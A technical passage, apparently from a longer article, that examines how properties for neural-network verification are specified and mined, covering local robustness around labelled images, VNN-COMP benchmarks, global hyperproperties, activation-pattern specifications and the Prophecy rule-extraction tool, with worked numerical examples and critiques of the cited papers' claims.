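They also calculate a statistical guarantee for each property. With N recorded cases and a permitted risk of error δ, the true accuracy should be at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) below the measured accuracy. For 50,000 cases and a risk of 5 per cent, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy here means the share of all cases in which the property is not violated, including those it does not cover, so a property that covers 1 per cent of the data could be wrong every time it applies and still be 99 per cent accurate. This is how every property in the radio task could pass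 the team's check of the guarantee even though the set's precision was only 43 per cent. The formula also assumes that the property was chosen before anyone saw the data, but AutoSpec derives the property from the same data it uses to calculate the guarantee.

To test whether the properties could expose errors, Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the upload speeds and ran a verifier on it. In one counterexample, the speed had risen steadily over the four measurements, but the network predicted a large drop. In another, the speed had been falling and the network predicted a rise. Real speeds do sometimes reverse like this, so neither prediction is certainly wrong, but an engineer would want to know why the network made them. The experiment covers only one four-layer network, which the team trained itself, so it does not show how often AutoSpec would find a fault in a network that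 is in use.

### What a reference can expose, and what it passes on

An independent reference can reveal an error that a network makes every time, which the network's own outputs cannot. If Aurora always lowers its rate on a good connection, a recording of another algorithm raising its rate under the same conditions would show the difference, unless the mining tool obscures it. SpecTRA obscured it by accepting any output that either reference produced anywhere in the region, so the more the references vary, the more outputs the property allows.

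A reference also passes on its own errors. If both video algorithms react badly to the same kind of connection, SpecTRA will turn that reaction into a requirement, and a network that reacts better will fail it. If engineers had extracted properties from Uber's path-prediction program and checked a replacement network against them, a network that correctly predicted Elaine Herzberg would cross might have counted as faulty. Recorded answers avoid this problem because they come from what happened rather than from a program's output, but as Jin and colleagues note, noisy or biased data can still produce false properties.

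How strongly a disagreement with the reference suggests an error depends on the network's purpose. The ACAS Xu networks are compressed copies of a table, so a difference from the table is an error unless there is a good reason for it. Katz and colleagues mention that the networks can sometimes outperform the table, because they give a smooth answer between its entries. Pensieve is meant to outperform the older algorithms, which it can do only by departing from them. An engineer can use those disagreements to find decisions to check, but she still has to decide whether Pensieve or the older algorithm is right.

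For camera perception, there is usually no older, trusted algorithm for identifying what is in the picture. Chaudhary and colleagues compare the role of their references to that of human perception in image classification. An engineer could use a second network as the reference. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the standard language for properties that allows one property to refer to several networks. But the second network may be wrong about the same images as the first.

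Even with a perfect reference, neither mining method would carry over easily to images. Both describe a situation by a range for each input, which works for a buffer or a download time. A range for each pixel describes pictures with similar brightness at each point, and a pedestrian who moves a metre to the left may fall outside it. AutoSpec's precision fell to 43 per cent on the radio task, which had as many inputs as a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than any image a car's camera records.

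## Robustness around labelled images as the default property

A range for each pixel is nevertheless the precondition in most of the properties that researchers verify for image networks. They take a picture that somebody has already labelled, let every pixel become slightly lighter or darker, and require the network to keep giving the labelled class. This requirement is local robustness. For a picture x with label c, a network that gives class j the score N_j, and a permitted change ε,

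for all x′, if |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then N_c(x′) > N_j(x′) for every other class j.

Consider a picture with four pixels, two on the left and two on the right, that shows a white stroke on one side. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A simple network adds up the brightness of each side and outputs the brighter side. In a picture labelled "left", the left pixels measure 0.9 and 0.8 and the right pixels 0.2 and 0.1, so the totals are 1.7 and 0.3 and the network outputs "left". If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.05, the worst case is that both left pixels darken and both right pixels brighten by 0.05. This reduces the margin from 1.4 to 1.2, so the network still outputs "left". The property therefore holds for every picture in the region, and would hold for any ε below 0.35.

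Interest in this property grew out of the discovery in 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Robustness is also convenient to specify. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the label gives the correct answer for one picture and the property requires the same answer only for pictures that look almost the same. Experts wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu, but a set of 10,000 labelled pictures yields 10,000 properties without anyone having to write them. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach "data as specification".

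### Ten of twelve image benchmarks

The verification competition VNN-COMP shows how common the approach still is. Its organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for a wrong result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track. By 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks and six in the extended track.

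Twelve of the 24 regular benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* concern networks that work with pictures of scenes, objects or digits, leaving aside one that reworks problems from earlier years. Ten of the twelve ask for robustness around a labelled picture. They differ mainly in the change that the network must tolerate:

| Pictures | Permitted change |
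|---|---|
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 1 of 255 brightness levels |
| Small photographs, networks trained for robustness | 1, 2 or 8 levels |
| German road signs | 1 to 15 levels |
| Larger photographs | changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |
| Objects in a room | camera shifts such as 0.01 millimetres or turns such as 0.00025 degrees |
| Handwritten digits | slanting, which a second network imitates |

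The two exceptions both attach an image generator to the network, so the inputs are a few numbers instead of pixels. In one, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and the network must estimate roughly that distance from the image. In the other, the steering output of an aircraft-taxiing network must stay close to a linear model of that output. Neither property compares the network's output with a real scene.

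The benchmarks' designers choose problems that will separate good verifiers from weak ones. The team behind the vision-transformer benchmark, for example, left out pictures that a basic method could verify, as well as those for which a standard attack found an adversarial example. That makes sense for a competition, but it means that neither the pictures nor the values of ε reflect what a car's camera would encounter. (Some researchers have instead measured how much a picture can change before people stop recognising what it shows.)

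Verifiers are improving faster than the properties they check. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to build a verifier in two months, and it took second place in 2026. This fits Dodds's expectation about AI and proofs. Some tools accept other kinds of property. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also checks fairness and tolerance to errors in a network's weights, but for video it still proves that small changes to the input leave the class the same.

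### How few new pictures the proofs cover

In the four-pixel example, a fainter stroke might have pixel values of 0.6 and 0.6 on the left and 0.1 and 0 on the right. The network classifies it correctly, but the proof for ε = 0.05 does not cover it because one of its pixels is 0.3 darker than in the labelled picture.

Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of pictures of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They defined distance as the largest difference at any one pixel. For every digit, even the two closest pictures were much more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest ε in the 2021 competition. Regions of that size around the training pictures therefore contained no test pictures, so proving robustness around every training picture would have proved nothing about the test pictures.

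This measure of distance is strict, since moving a pen stroke one pixel to the left turns some pixels from black to white. But Geng and colleagues also found the provable regions much too small with straight-line distance, which takes every pixel into account.

A larger ε does not solve the problem. Geng and colleagues show a test picture of a 1 and the training picture closest to it. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 lies 0.2 from that training picture, closer than the test picture is. Any region around the training picture large enough to include the test picture would also include the adversarial example, so the property would be false. They propose defining regions by which of the network's neurons are on or off, instead of by pixels.

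### What the label contributes

A robustness property defined around a labelled image depends on the label being correct. One MNIST test picture is labelled 7, but the network classifies it as a 1. Geng and colleagues show it with several similar cases and argue that a person would agree with the network. For a mislabelled picture like this, a network can satisfy the property only by giving the wrong answer throughout the region around it, so a network that classifies the digit correctly fails.

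Many versions of the property don't use a person's label. The formula that Geng and colleagues give requires the network to assign nearby pictures the same class it assigns the original. This makes no difference when the network classifies the original correctly. But suppose it misses every pedestrian under an umbrella. If a person has correctly labelled one of these pictures, the picture itself is a counterexample, and an engineer can find it by running the network once, without a verifier. If the network's own answer replaces the label, the property holds as long as the network also misses the pedestrian in all nearby pictures, and a verifier may prove that it does.

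The same difficulty arises if engineers try to close the coverage gap by verifying the region around each new image while the car is driving. Those images have no labels, so a proof would show that the answer is stable but not that it is correct.

Robustness also treats all errors alike. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, point out that a driving system may be able to mistake a dog for a cat, but must not mistake a tree for another car. They propose assigning a distance d(i, j) to each confusion of class i with class j, and limiting the expected distance:

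Σ_j d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ t,

where i is the true class, P(j | x) is the probability that the network gives to class j, and t is the limit.

Suppose the distance from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" is set at 1 and the distance from "pedestrian" to "shadow" at 10. For an image of a pedestrian, a network that gives "pedestrian" probability 0.6 and "cyclist" 0.4 has an expected distance of 0.4. A network that gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "shadow" 0.1 has an expected distance of 1. A limit of 0.5 rejects the second network, although ordinary robustness would accept both because "pedestrian" is the top answer in each. Someone still has to choose the distances, and Qin and colleagues verify the property only around labelled images.

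The competition's object-detection benchmark has a related weakness. It requires at least one of the network's boxes to identify the labelled object with enough confidence, but it allows extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could also cause an accident if a car brakes for them.

### A joint tolerance for 23 points on an aircraft

Which errors matter can also be decided by how the rest of the system uses the output. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) studies a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft in a photograph. A separate algorithm then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera from these points. A small error in one point may hardly affect that result, so the useful requirement is a limit on the error in position and orientation.

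Luo and Liu convert this limit into a joint limit on the errors of all 23 points. An earlier method gave each point its own limit, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose the calculation tolerates any two errors e₁ and e₂ with |e₁ + e₂| ≤ 4. Separate limits must be safe even when both errors reach them, so an engineer might limit each error to 2 in size. This would rule out e₁ = 3 and e₂ = 0, even though the calculation tolerates that pair.

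The precondition is also more realistic than a range for each pixel. Luo and Liu paste a person, vehicle or other airport object into a copy of the photograph, and the property covers every blend of the original with one to four such copies. The verifier calculates a set that contains all the outputs the network could produce for these blends, and searches it for a combination of points that breaks the joint limit. If it finds none, the property is proved; otherwise the result is undecided, because the set also includes outputs the network cannot produce.

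They tried this on 200 photographs. With one altered copy, in which the object does not cover the aircraft, the results were:

| Permitted rotation error | Original already within the limit | Passed 100 random tests | Proved with joint limit | Proved with separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 200 | 200 | 199 | 95 |
| 5° | 198 | 198 | 196 | 0 |
| 2° | 190 | 190 | 136 | 0 |
| 1° | 97 | 86 | 10 | 0 |

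The permitted position error shrinks with the rotation error, from 4 metres in two directions and 20 in the third to a tenth of those distances. The joint limit is clearly better, although it also yields few proofs at the strictest setting. Objects in front of the aircraft make the task harder. With four altered copies of that kind, the share of proofs at the loosest setting falls to 52 per cent, even though all the photographs pass the random tests.

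Luo and Liu calculate their success rates only from photographs on which the network was already accurate enough, which excludes 103 of the 200 at the strictest setting. Comparing the network's output with the true points, which people had marked, exposed those errors before verification began. The proofs then show that an accurate answer stays accurate when a particular object appears in a particular place. They cover a half-faded person, which a camera would not record, but not the same person standing a few metres further along. The conversion from position and orientation to points is approximate, so strictly speaking the proofs apply only to the points.

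### Properties that cover every possible picture

A global specification avoids the coverage problem because it applies to all inputs, not just those near labelled pictures. The obvious candidate requires any two pictures that differ by at most ε at each pixel to receive the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that this would force the network to give every picture the same class. For example, a picture of a pedestrian can be gradually blended into one of an empty road in 20 equal steps, with no pixel changing by more than 0.05 in any step. If ε = 0.05, the class can't change at any step, so both pictures must get the same class.

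Boetius and Leue describe three ways around this:

- The scores may change, but only by a limited amount between neighbouring pictures. Over 20 steps the small changes can add up to a different class.
- The network gets an extra answer meaning "not robust here", which it can use near the boundary between two classes.
- The change in the scores may be at most K times the change in the picture, for some fixed K. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

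All three properties compare two runs of the same network, whereas most verifiers are built for one network with one input. Boetius and Leue therefore combine two copies of the network into a larger one. A small network before the copies generates the pairs of pictures, and another after them returns a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the property. An existing verifier can then check that the number is never negative.

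Roy and colleagues explain that with such workarounds, a verifier cannot share calculations between the copies in the merged network, and the network it checks is not the file that engineers install. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need to merge the copies. Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition were available only in that version. Two of them concern ACAS Xu and one concerns adaptive cruise control, so most of the early use is outside vision.

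The larger difficulty for perception is that none of the three properties refers to what is in the picture. A network that gives every picture identical scores satisfies the first and third, and one that always outputs "not robust here" satisfies the second. Global specifications cover the pictures that local robustness leaves out, but they drop the label, which was the only link to ground truth.

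### Defects that robustness does find

Robustness has one great advantage over most of the requirements that engineers would like to verify, which is that a verifier can actually check it. It also finds faults that an ordinary accuracy test misses. One 2026 benchmark uses networks whose developers trained them specifically to be robust. Before the competition, its designer ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The last column below follows by subtraction:

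| Pictures and permitted change | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Undecided | Correct, but with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |

In the first row, changing each pixel by at most two brightness levels is enough to turn the network's right answer into a wrong one for about one picture in nine. Random camera noise would rarely produce the required pattern, but an attacker could. Testing is a poor substitute for proof here because, as Qin and colleagues warn, a weak attack finds few adversarial examples and makes a network look safer than it is.

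The first two rows also suggest that greater robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network trained to tolerate changes of eight levels classifies far fewer of them correctly than the one trained for two. Making a pedestrian detector more robust in this way might therefore cause it to miss more pedestrians. Even so, no safety requirement could justify a detector that misses a pedestrian because of a change too small for a person to see, so each of these counterexamples is a real fault.

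## Activation patterns mined from a digit classifier

Robustness proofs cover few new pictures because two pictures of the same digit usually differ greatly at some pixel. Their activations inside the network may be much more alike. Geng and colleagues observed that pictures of the same digit tend to share many active neurons and many inactive ones, and they proposed using this pattern as the precondition of a property. A short program extracts the pattern from the trained network and its labelled training pictures, so nobody has to write the precondition by hand.

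A neural activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of sets of neurons. A picture follows the pattern if it turns on every neuron in A and none in D. All other neurons can be on or off.

### Counting which neurons fire

To mine the pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run all the training pictures with that label through the network and count how often each neuron is on. If f_k is the share of pictures that turn on neuron k, then

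k belongs to A if f_k ≥ δ, and to D if f_k ≤ 1 − δ.

The threshold δ must be above 0.5, since otherwise a neuron could belong to both sets. A lower δ puts more neurons in the pattern, so fewer pictures follow it.

Their smallest example is a network of six neurons that sorts 20 points on a plane into green and red. With + for on and − for off, the points produce these states:

| Class | States of the six neurons | Points |
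|---|---|---|
| Green | + − − + − + | 8 |
| Green | + + − + − + | 2 |
| Red | + + − − + − | 7 |
| Red | − + − − + − | 2 |
| Red | + + − − + + | 1 |

At δ = 1.00, the pattern includes a neuron only if it has the same state for all ten points of the class. Among the green points only neuron 2 varies, so the green pattern is (+, \*, −, +, −, +), where \* marks a free neuron. Among the red points neurons 1 and 6 vary, so the red pattern is (\*, +, −, −, +, \*). (The paper mistakenly swaps the signs for neurons 4 and 5 in the red pattern.) No point can match both patterns, because green requires neuron 4 to be on and red requires it to be off.

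At δ = 0.80, the red pattern also includes neuron 1, which is on for eight of the ten points, and neuron 6, which is off for nine. The pattern becomes (+, +, −, −, +, −). Two points fail the requirement on neuron 1 and a different point fails the one on neuron 6, so only seven of the ten red points follow the whole pattern, which is less than 80 per cent. With hundreds of neurons, these failures accumulate, so a pattern mined at δ = 0.99 can miss a fifth of its own class.

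The property to be proved for the pattern P_c of a class c is

for all x, if x follows P_c, then N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other class j.

Geng and colleagues call this NAP robustness, but "class property" is a plainer name. To check it, they give the verifier Marabou the network's equations, the neuron states that the pattern requires, and the negated conclusion that another class scores higher. If no input satisfies all three, the property holds. The pattern also makes verification easier because it fixes the states of many neurons in advance.

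### What Marabou proved about the digit 1

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues used two networks from the 2021 verification competition, with four and six layers of 256 neurons. They took a picture of a 1 that has adversarial examples within a distance of 0.2 and asked Marabou about each of the nine wrong answers separately:

| Pictures covered | Wrong digits ruled out | Wrong digits with a counterexample | Undecided |
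|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of the picture | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within 0.2, following the pattern at δ = 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Within 0.2, following the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Any picture that follows the pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The proof in the last row covers every possible picture that follows the pattern, with no distance limit. That includes 959 (84 per cent) of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1. Robustness proofs around the training pictures would have covered none of them. The pattern at δ = 1.00 includes 1,124 of the test pictures, but it is too loose because some pictures that follow it get the answer 0, 2, 8 or 9.

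The paper's abstract describes the 84 per cent as a share of the MNIST data, but it applies only to the digit 1, which has the highest coverage of the ten. The digit 8 has the lowest, at 71 per cent. Adding up the figures for all ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test pictures:

| δ | Follow the pattern for their own label | Follow the pattern for another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
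| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues also proved that no picture can follow the patterns for two different digits, so the 24 matches are 24 different pictures. At δ = 1.00, they could construct a picture that follows both patterns in any pair, so the 208 matches may include some pictures more than once.

The only reported proof of the class property over all possible pictures is for the digit 1. The same proof would fail for the 9, because Marabou found a picture that follows the 9's pattern at δ = 0.99 but that the network scores higher as a 4 than as a 9.

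That counterexample came from an experiment that combined a pattern with a distance limit. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST pictures from the competition that were known to have adversarial examples nearby. When the precondition also required the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved robustness for all seven pictures at a distance of 0.05, and for all except the picture of a 9 at 0.3. The network was no more robust than before. The adversarial examples still exist, but they don't follow the pattern, so the property no longer covers them.

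### Seven small photographs

The results are weaker for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Geng and colleagues used a network with 2,568 ReLU neurons and seven photographs that were known to have adversarial examples nearby. They found no pattern at δ = 1.00, presumably because no neuron had the same state for every training photograph of a class. For lower thresholds, the number of proofs out of seven was:

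| Permitted change at each pixel | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

(At 0.024 and δ = 0.95, Marabou ran out of time on two photographs for which it found a proof at 0.12. A proof for the larger region includes the smaller one, so that entry could be 4.)

Each proof rules out only one of the nine wrong classes. Geng and colleagues emphasise that a change of 0.12 is ten times what could be verified before, which makes the region 10³⁰⁷² times larger, because each of the 3,072 input numbers has ten times the range. But this compares the regions before the pattern removes part of them. On MNIST, fewer than 8 per cent of the test pictures follow their own pattern at δ = 0.90. Geng and colleagues give no such figure for CIFAR-10, and they don't say whether the seven photographs themselves follow the patterns. If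 no picture in a region does, the property is true only because it applies to nothing, just as the Tempe recording never violated the requirement about pedestrians because the software never recognised one.

### Why a proved pattern can contain the network's errors

An engineer would like to know that every picture that follows the pattern for 1 actually shows a 1. Marabou has proved that the network answers "1" for every picture that follows the pattern. To conclude from this proof that the pictures show 1s, she would also have to know that the network's answers are correct for them. That is a claim about the network's accuracy, which nobody could specify in the first place.

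The mining program does use human labels, because it counts neuron activations over pictures that somebody has labelled 1. But it never uses pictures with other labels, so the count does not exclude a 7 that turns on the same neurons as a 1.

The four-pixel network that finds a white stroke shows how a consistent error gets into a proved property. Let L and R be the total brightness of the left and right sides. The network can be written with two neurons:

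a = ReLU(L − R)

b = ReLU(R − L)

It outputs "left" if a is larger and "right" if b is larger. This works for white strokes on a black background, and the mined pattern for "right" is a off and b on.

Suppose the picture shows a black stroke on the left of a white background, with pixel values of 0.1 and 0.2 on the left and 0.9 and 0.8 on the right. Then L = 0.3 and R = 1.7, so a = 0 and b = 1.4, and the network outputs "right". It gets the side wrong for every black stroke, and every black stroke on the left follows the pattern for "right". The class property is easy to prove, because b can be on only if R is larger than L, and then the network outputs "right". The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong output for these pictures.

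A proved property could cover pictures of pedestrians under umbrellas in the same way, if the network classifies them all as lamp posts and they follow the activation pattern for "lamp post".

Correct labels can expose such an error, depending on δ. Suppose that 3 per cent of the training pictures labelled "left" show black strokes. Neuron a is then on for 97 per cent of the pictures with that label, and neuron b for 3 per cent. At δ = 0.99 neither neuron is consistent enough to enter the pattern, so the pattern is empty, every picture follows it, and the verifier finds a counterexample. At δ = 0.95 both neurons enter, the pattern becomes a on and b off, and the proof succeeds. The pictures with black strokes no longer follow the pattern for their label, so the property does not cover them. An engineer who lowers δ until the verifier succeeds may therefore be removing the network's errors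 from the specification. She could have found the same errors more easily by comparing the network's answers with the labels. In a draft of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that δ is meant to allow for noisy data and difficult pictures the network cannot classify accurately.

The proof may also add little for a new picture, because checking whether the picture follows the pattern means running it through the network, which already produces the answer. A match shows that the picture affects the network in much the same way as most training pictures of that class. This may be a useful sign that the picture is ordinary, and a runtime monitor, which checks a condition while the system is operating, could use it. Of the 7,839 test pictures that follow some pattern at δ = 0.99, only 24, or 0.3 per cent, have a different label from the pattern's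 class. But this is a test result that depends on the labels.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the proved pattern is "to some extent" a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. In their preprint, they use the more cautious word "candidate". Both descriptions are generous, because the network can only answer with one of ten digits. A letter, a scribble or random noise counts as a 1 under this definition if it turns the right neurons on and off.

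### The picture labelled 7

If Marabou has proved the class property for a pattern, the network is certain to give that pattern's digit for any picture that follows it, so the network disagrees with the label whenever such a picture is labelled as another digit. The 24 such test pictures at δ = 0.99 are spread over nine patterns, with one to four for each. None follows the pattern for 1, the only pattern for which the 2023 paper reports a proof over all possible pictures.

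This is good evidence for that pattern, but it comes from testing. If new pictures resemble the test set, 959 matches with no exceptions are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

According to the paper, however, the test picture labelled 7 that the network classifies as a 1 follows the verified pattern for 1. This contradicts the paper's table, which lists no such picture at δ = 0.99. The appendix offers a possible explanation. It shows 28 pictures that follow the pattern for a digit other than their label, including a 7 classified as a 1, and marks them all with a value that corresponds to δ = 1.00. At that threshold, eight test pictures with other labels follow the pattern for 1, and the 7 is probably one of them. If so, no proof covers it, because Marabou found counterexamples to the looser pattern.

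Geng and colleagues blame the labels of these pictures, not the network, and they may well be right about many of them. But they selected the 28 pictures as interesting examples from up to 208, and relied on their own judgement, not a survey of readers. More importantly, they had to look at the pictures to decide whether the network or the label was right, because they could not have determined this from the pattern or the proof. Blaming the labels would also be less convincing for a car, since a doubtful label does not change whether somebody was crossing the road.

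They go further and argue that, apart from such noisy samples, the patterns are ideal, meaning that every picture follows the pattern for its own digit and no picture can follow two. No single threshold achieves both. At δ = 1.00, only 251 test pictures fail to follow their own digit's pattern, but the patterns overlap. At δ = 0.99, the overlap disappears, but 2,185 pictures fail, far too many to blame on bad labels.

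### Minimal patterns

A mined pattern usually contains neurons that the proof does not need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for minimal patterns, for which the class property holds but would fail if any more neurons were left unconstrained.

Their basic method, Coarsen, starts with the mined pattern and checks that Marabou can prove the class property for it. Then, for each neuron in turn, it drops the pattern's requirement on that neuron and calls Marabou again. If the proof fails, Coarsen puts the requirement back. One pass is enough, because any counterexample that matches a pattern also matches every looser version of it.

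A network can have several minimal patterns, and which one Coarsen finds depends on the order in which it tries the neurons. It also keeps a neuron whenever Marabou takes longer than five minutes, so the result may still contain a few unnecessary ones. For three digits and the network with four layers, the results were:

| Digit | Neurons in the mined pattern | Neurons after Coarsen | Test pictures covered before | Test pictures covered after |
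|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The coverage figures refer only to test pictures of the pattern's own digit. The later paper's starting figure for the digit 1 is lower than the 84 per cent in the 2023 paper, although both use δ = 0.99, so the improvement is best measured using only the later paper's figures. The improvement is still large, as a third of the neurons in the pattern for 1 are unnecessary and the proof now covers nearly all the test pictures of a 1.

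Coarsen calls Marabou once for each neuron in the mined pattern, which for the digit 1 could take 62 hours if every call reached the time limit. Two other methods are faster but cover less. One frees random groups of neurons together, and reached 93.7 per cent coverage for the digit 1 in 27 calls. The other uses adversarial examples. It retains any neuron whose state in an adversarial example contradicts the pattern, because that neuron may be what excludes the example, and frees the rest. It reached 85.5 per cent coverage in 18 calls.

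Geng and colleagues also estimate that the region covered by the pattern for 1 grows by a factor of a million. They start from a typical training picture, change one pixel at a time until the picture no longer follows the pattern, and multiply the resulting ranges. Because MNIST pictures have 784 pixels, a millionfold increase means the average range grows by less than 2 per cent. The coverage of test pictures is a much better measure of the improvement.

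Larger networks cannot yet be verified this way. For VGG-19, a well-known image classifier, the team could estimate patterns for the 8,192 neurons in its last layers, but could not verify them. These patterns rejected every adversarial example the team generated, but they also rejected, on average, about 60 per cent of the ordinary training pictures of their own class.

None of this answers the objection that the proof concerns only the network's answer. Coarsen frees a neuron if the network still gives the same answer without the requirement on that neuron, regardless of what the picture shows. In the four-pixel network, it would free neuron a from the pattern for "right", because b alone is enough for the proof. The black strokes on the left would still follow the pattern.

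Loosening a pattern cannot reduce this problem, because every misclassified picture that follows the mined pattern also follows the minimal one, and others may too. In the 2023 figures, one test picture with another label follows the pattern for 0, and three follow the pattern for 4. It is unclear whether the 2025 paper started from the same patterns, because its coverage figures are different. If it did, its proofs guarantee that the network disagrees with the labels of all four pictures, and the minimal patterns still include those pictures. The loosest possible condition under which the network answers "1" is that it answers "1", and that condition includes every picture it mistakes for a 1.

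In the draft of their paper, Geng and colleagues state that a picture that follows a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class". In the published version, they claim only that it can be "provably classified within the corresponding class", which is what Marabou proved.

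## Rules extracted from inner layers: the Prophecy tool

Geng and colleagues always use the same postcondition, that the network gives a particular answer. Prophecy, another tool that extracts rules from neuron activations, lets its user choose the postcondition. One option is that the network's answer is correct. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, the contractor KBR and Carnegie Mellon University, describe the current, automated version in *Prophecy* (2025).

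The choice matters because a verifier can prove that a network answers "5", but people can only test whether "5" is correct.

### From recorded activations to a rule

Prophecy works in six steps:

1. It runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activation of each neuron in a chosen layer, either as on or off or as a number.
2. It labels each input according to whether the postcondition holds.
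3. It trains a decision tree to predict these labels. AutoSpec's trees split the data by the network's inputs, but Prophecy's split it by the activations.
4. It reads each path through the tree as a rule, and keeps the rule only if every training input that follows it has the same label.
5. It tests the rules on other data.
6. For a chosen class, it takes the rule that the most training inputs follow and asks Marabou to prove it.

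The 2019 paper illustrates the method with a network that assigns points (x₁, x₂) to class 1 or class 2. Its first layer has two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Its second layer also has two:

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b)

d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The network answers "class 1" if c is larger than d. For five inputs, the records are:

| Input | a | b | Network answers "class 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
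| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The network assigns class 1 to both inputs with a on and b off, so Prophecy keeps this path as a rule. It discards the path with both neurons on because the network assigns different classes to the two inputs that follow it. The rule is easy to prove. When a is on and b is off, c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0, so c is always larger than d.

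### What happens when a proof fails

For a real network, the 2025 tool uses Marabou to check only some of the inputs that follow the rule. It collects the training inputs that follow the rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer. Marabou then searches within these limits for an input that the network assigns to another class. A picture with a bright dot in a corner where no training picture had one is outside the limits, so Marabou does not check it, even if it follows the rule.

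If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the tool fixes the layer's neurons at the values they have for one training picture and tries again. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. Gopinath and colleagues point out that this last attempt always succeeds, so the procedure always ends. But the resulting rule covers only one picture, and running the network once would show the same thing. A rule that Prophecy reports as proved may therefore hold for a large region or for a single training picture, depending on which attempt succeeded.

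### Rules that experts could read

The 2019 team also mined rules from one of the ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 inputs. A rule for "clear of conflict" in the fifth of the network's six layers covered 109,417 of them. The team tightened the rule twice before the verifier Reluplex could prove it. The proof took less than five minutes.

An engineer cannot easily judge a list of neurons, so the team converted some related rules into ranges for the network's inputs. According to one of these, the network advises "clear of conflict" when

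- the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, at an angle of 96 to 144 degrees from straight ahead
- its relative heading is −162 degrees and its speed is 300 feet per second
- the aircraft's own speed is between 414 and 507 feet per second.

Experts on the system confirmed that properties like this one, extracted from the network, were valid, and that at least one was new to them. They could judge these properties because they understand distances and speeds. For digits, Gopinath and colleagues could only draw the pixel ranges as blurred pictures for developers to look at.

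Mined rules can also help prove a property that somebody else has written. To prove that A implies B, an engineer can look for a rule R in a middle layer, then prove that A implies R and that R implies B. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one ACAS Xu property directly and seven minutes this way. A direct proof of another property timed out after 12 hours, but the proof with mined rules took about three hours, partly because many checks ran in parallel. Since people have already chosen A and B, the rule only has to be true of the network and need not be a good requirement.

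### The proofs for the digits 5 and 2

The 2025 paper demonstrates the tool on a small MNIST network. The postcondition is that the network outputs a certain digit and that this digit is correct. This improves on counting activations within one class, because Prophecy discards a path as mixed if it leads to both correct and incorrect answers. The paper lists three example rules. As with AutoSpec, precision measures how often a rule is right when it applies. Recall here is the share of images meeting the postcondition to which the rule applies.

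| Postcondition | Neurons in the layer | Test precision | Test recall | Result from Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 5 | 10 | 100% | 78.2% | proved in 15 seconds |
| Correctly classified as 2 | 32 | 94.7% | 18.4% | proved against six of the nine other digits |
| Misclassified | 32 | 80.0% | 30.0% | none reported |

All three rules have a precision of 100 per cent on the training data, but only because the tool discards any rule that doesn't.

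Marabou checked only that the network outputs "5" or "2", not whether that output is correct, so it did not check the postcondition in the table.

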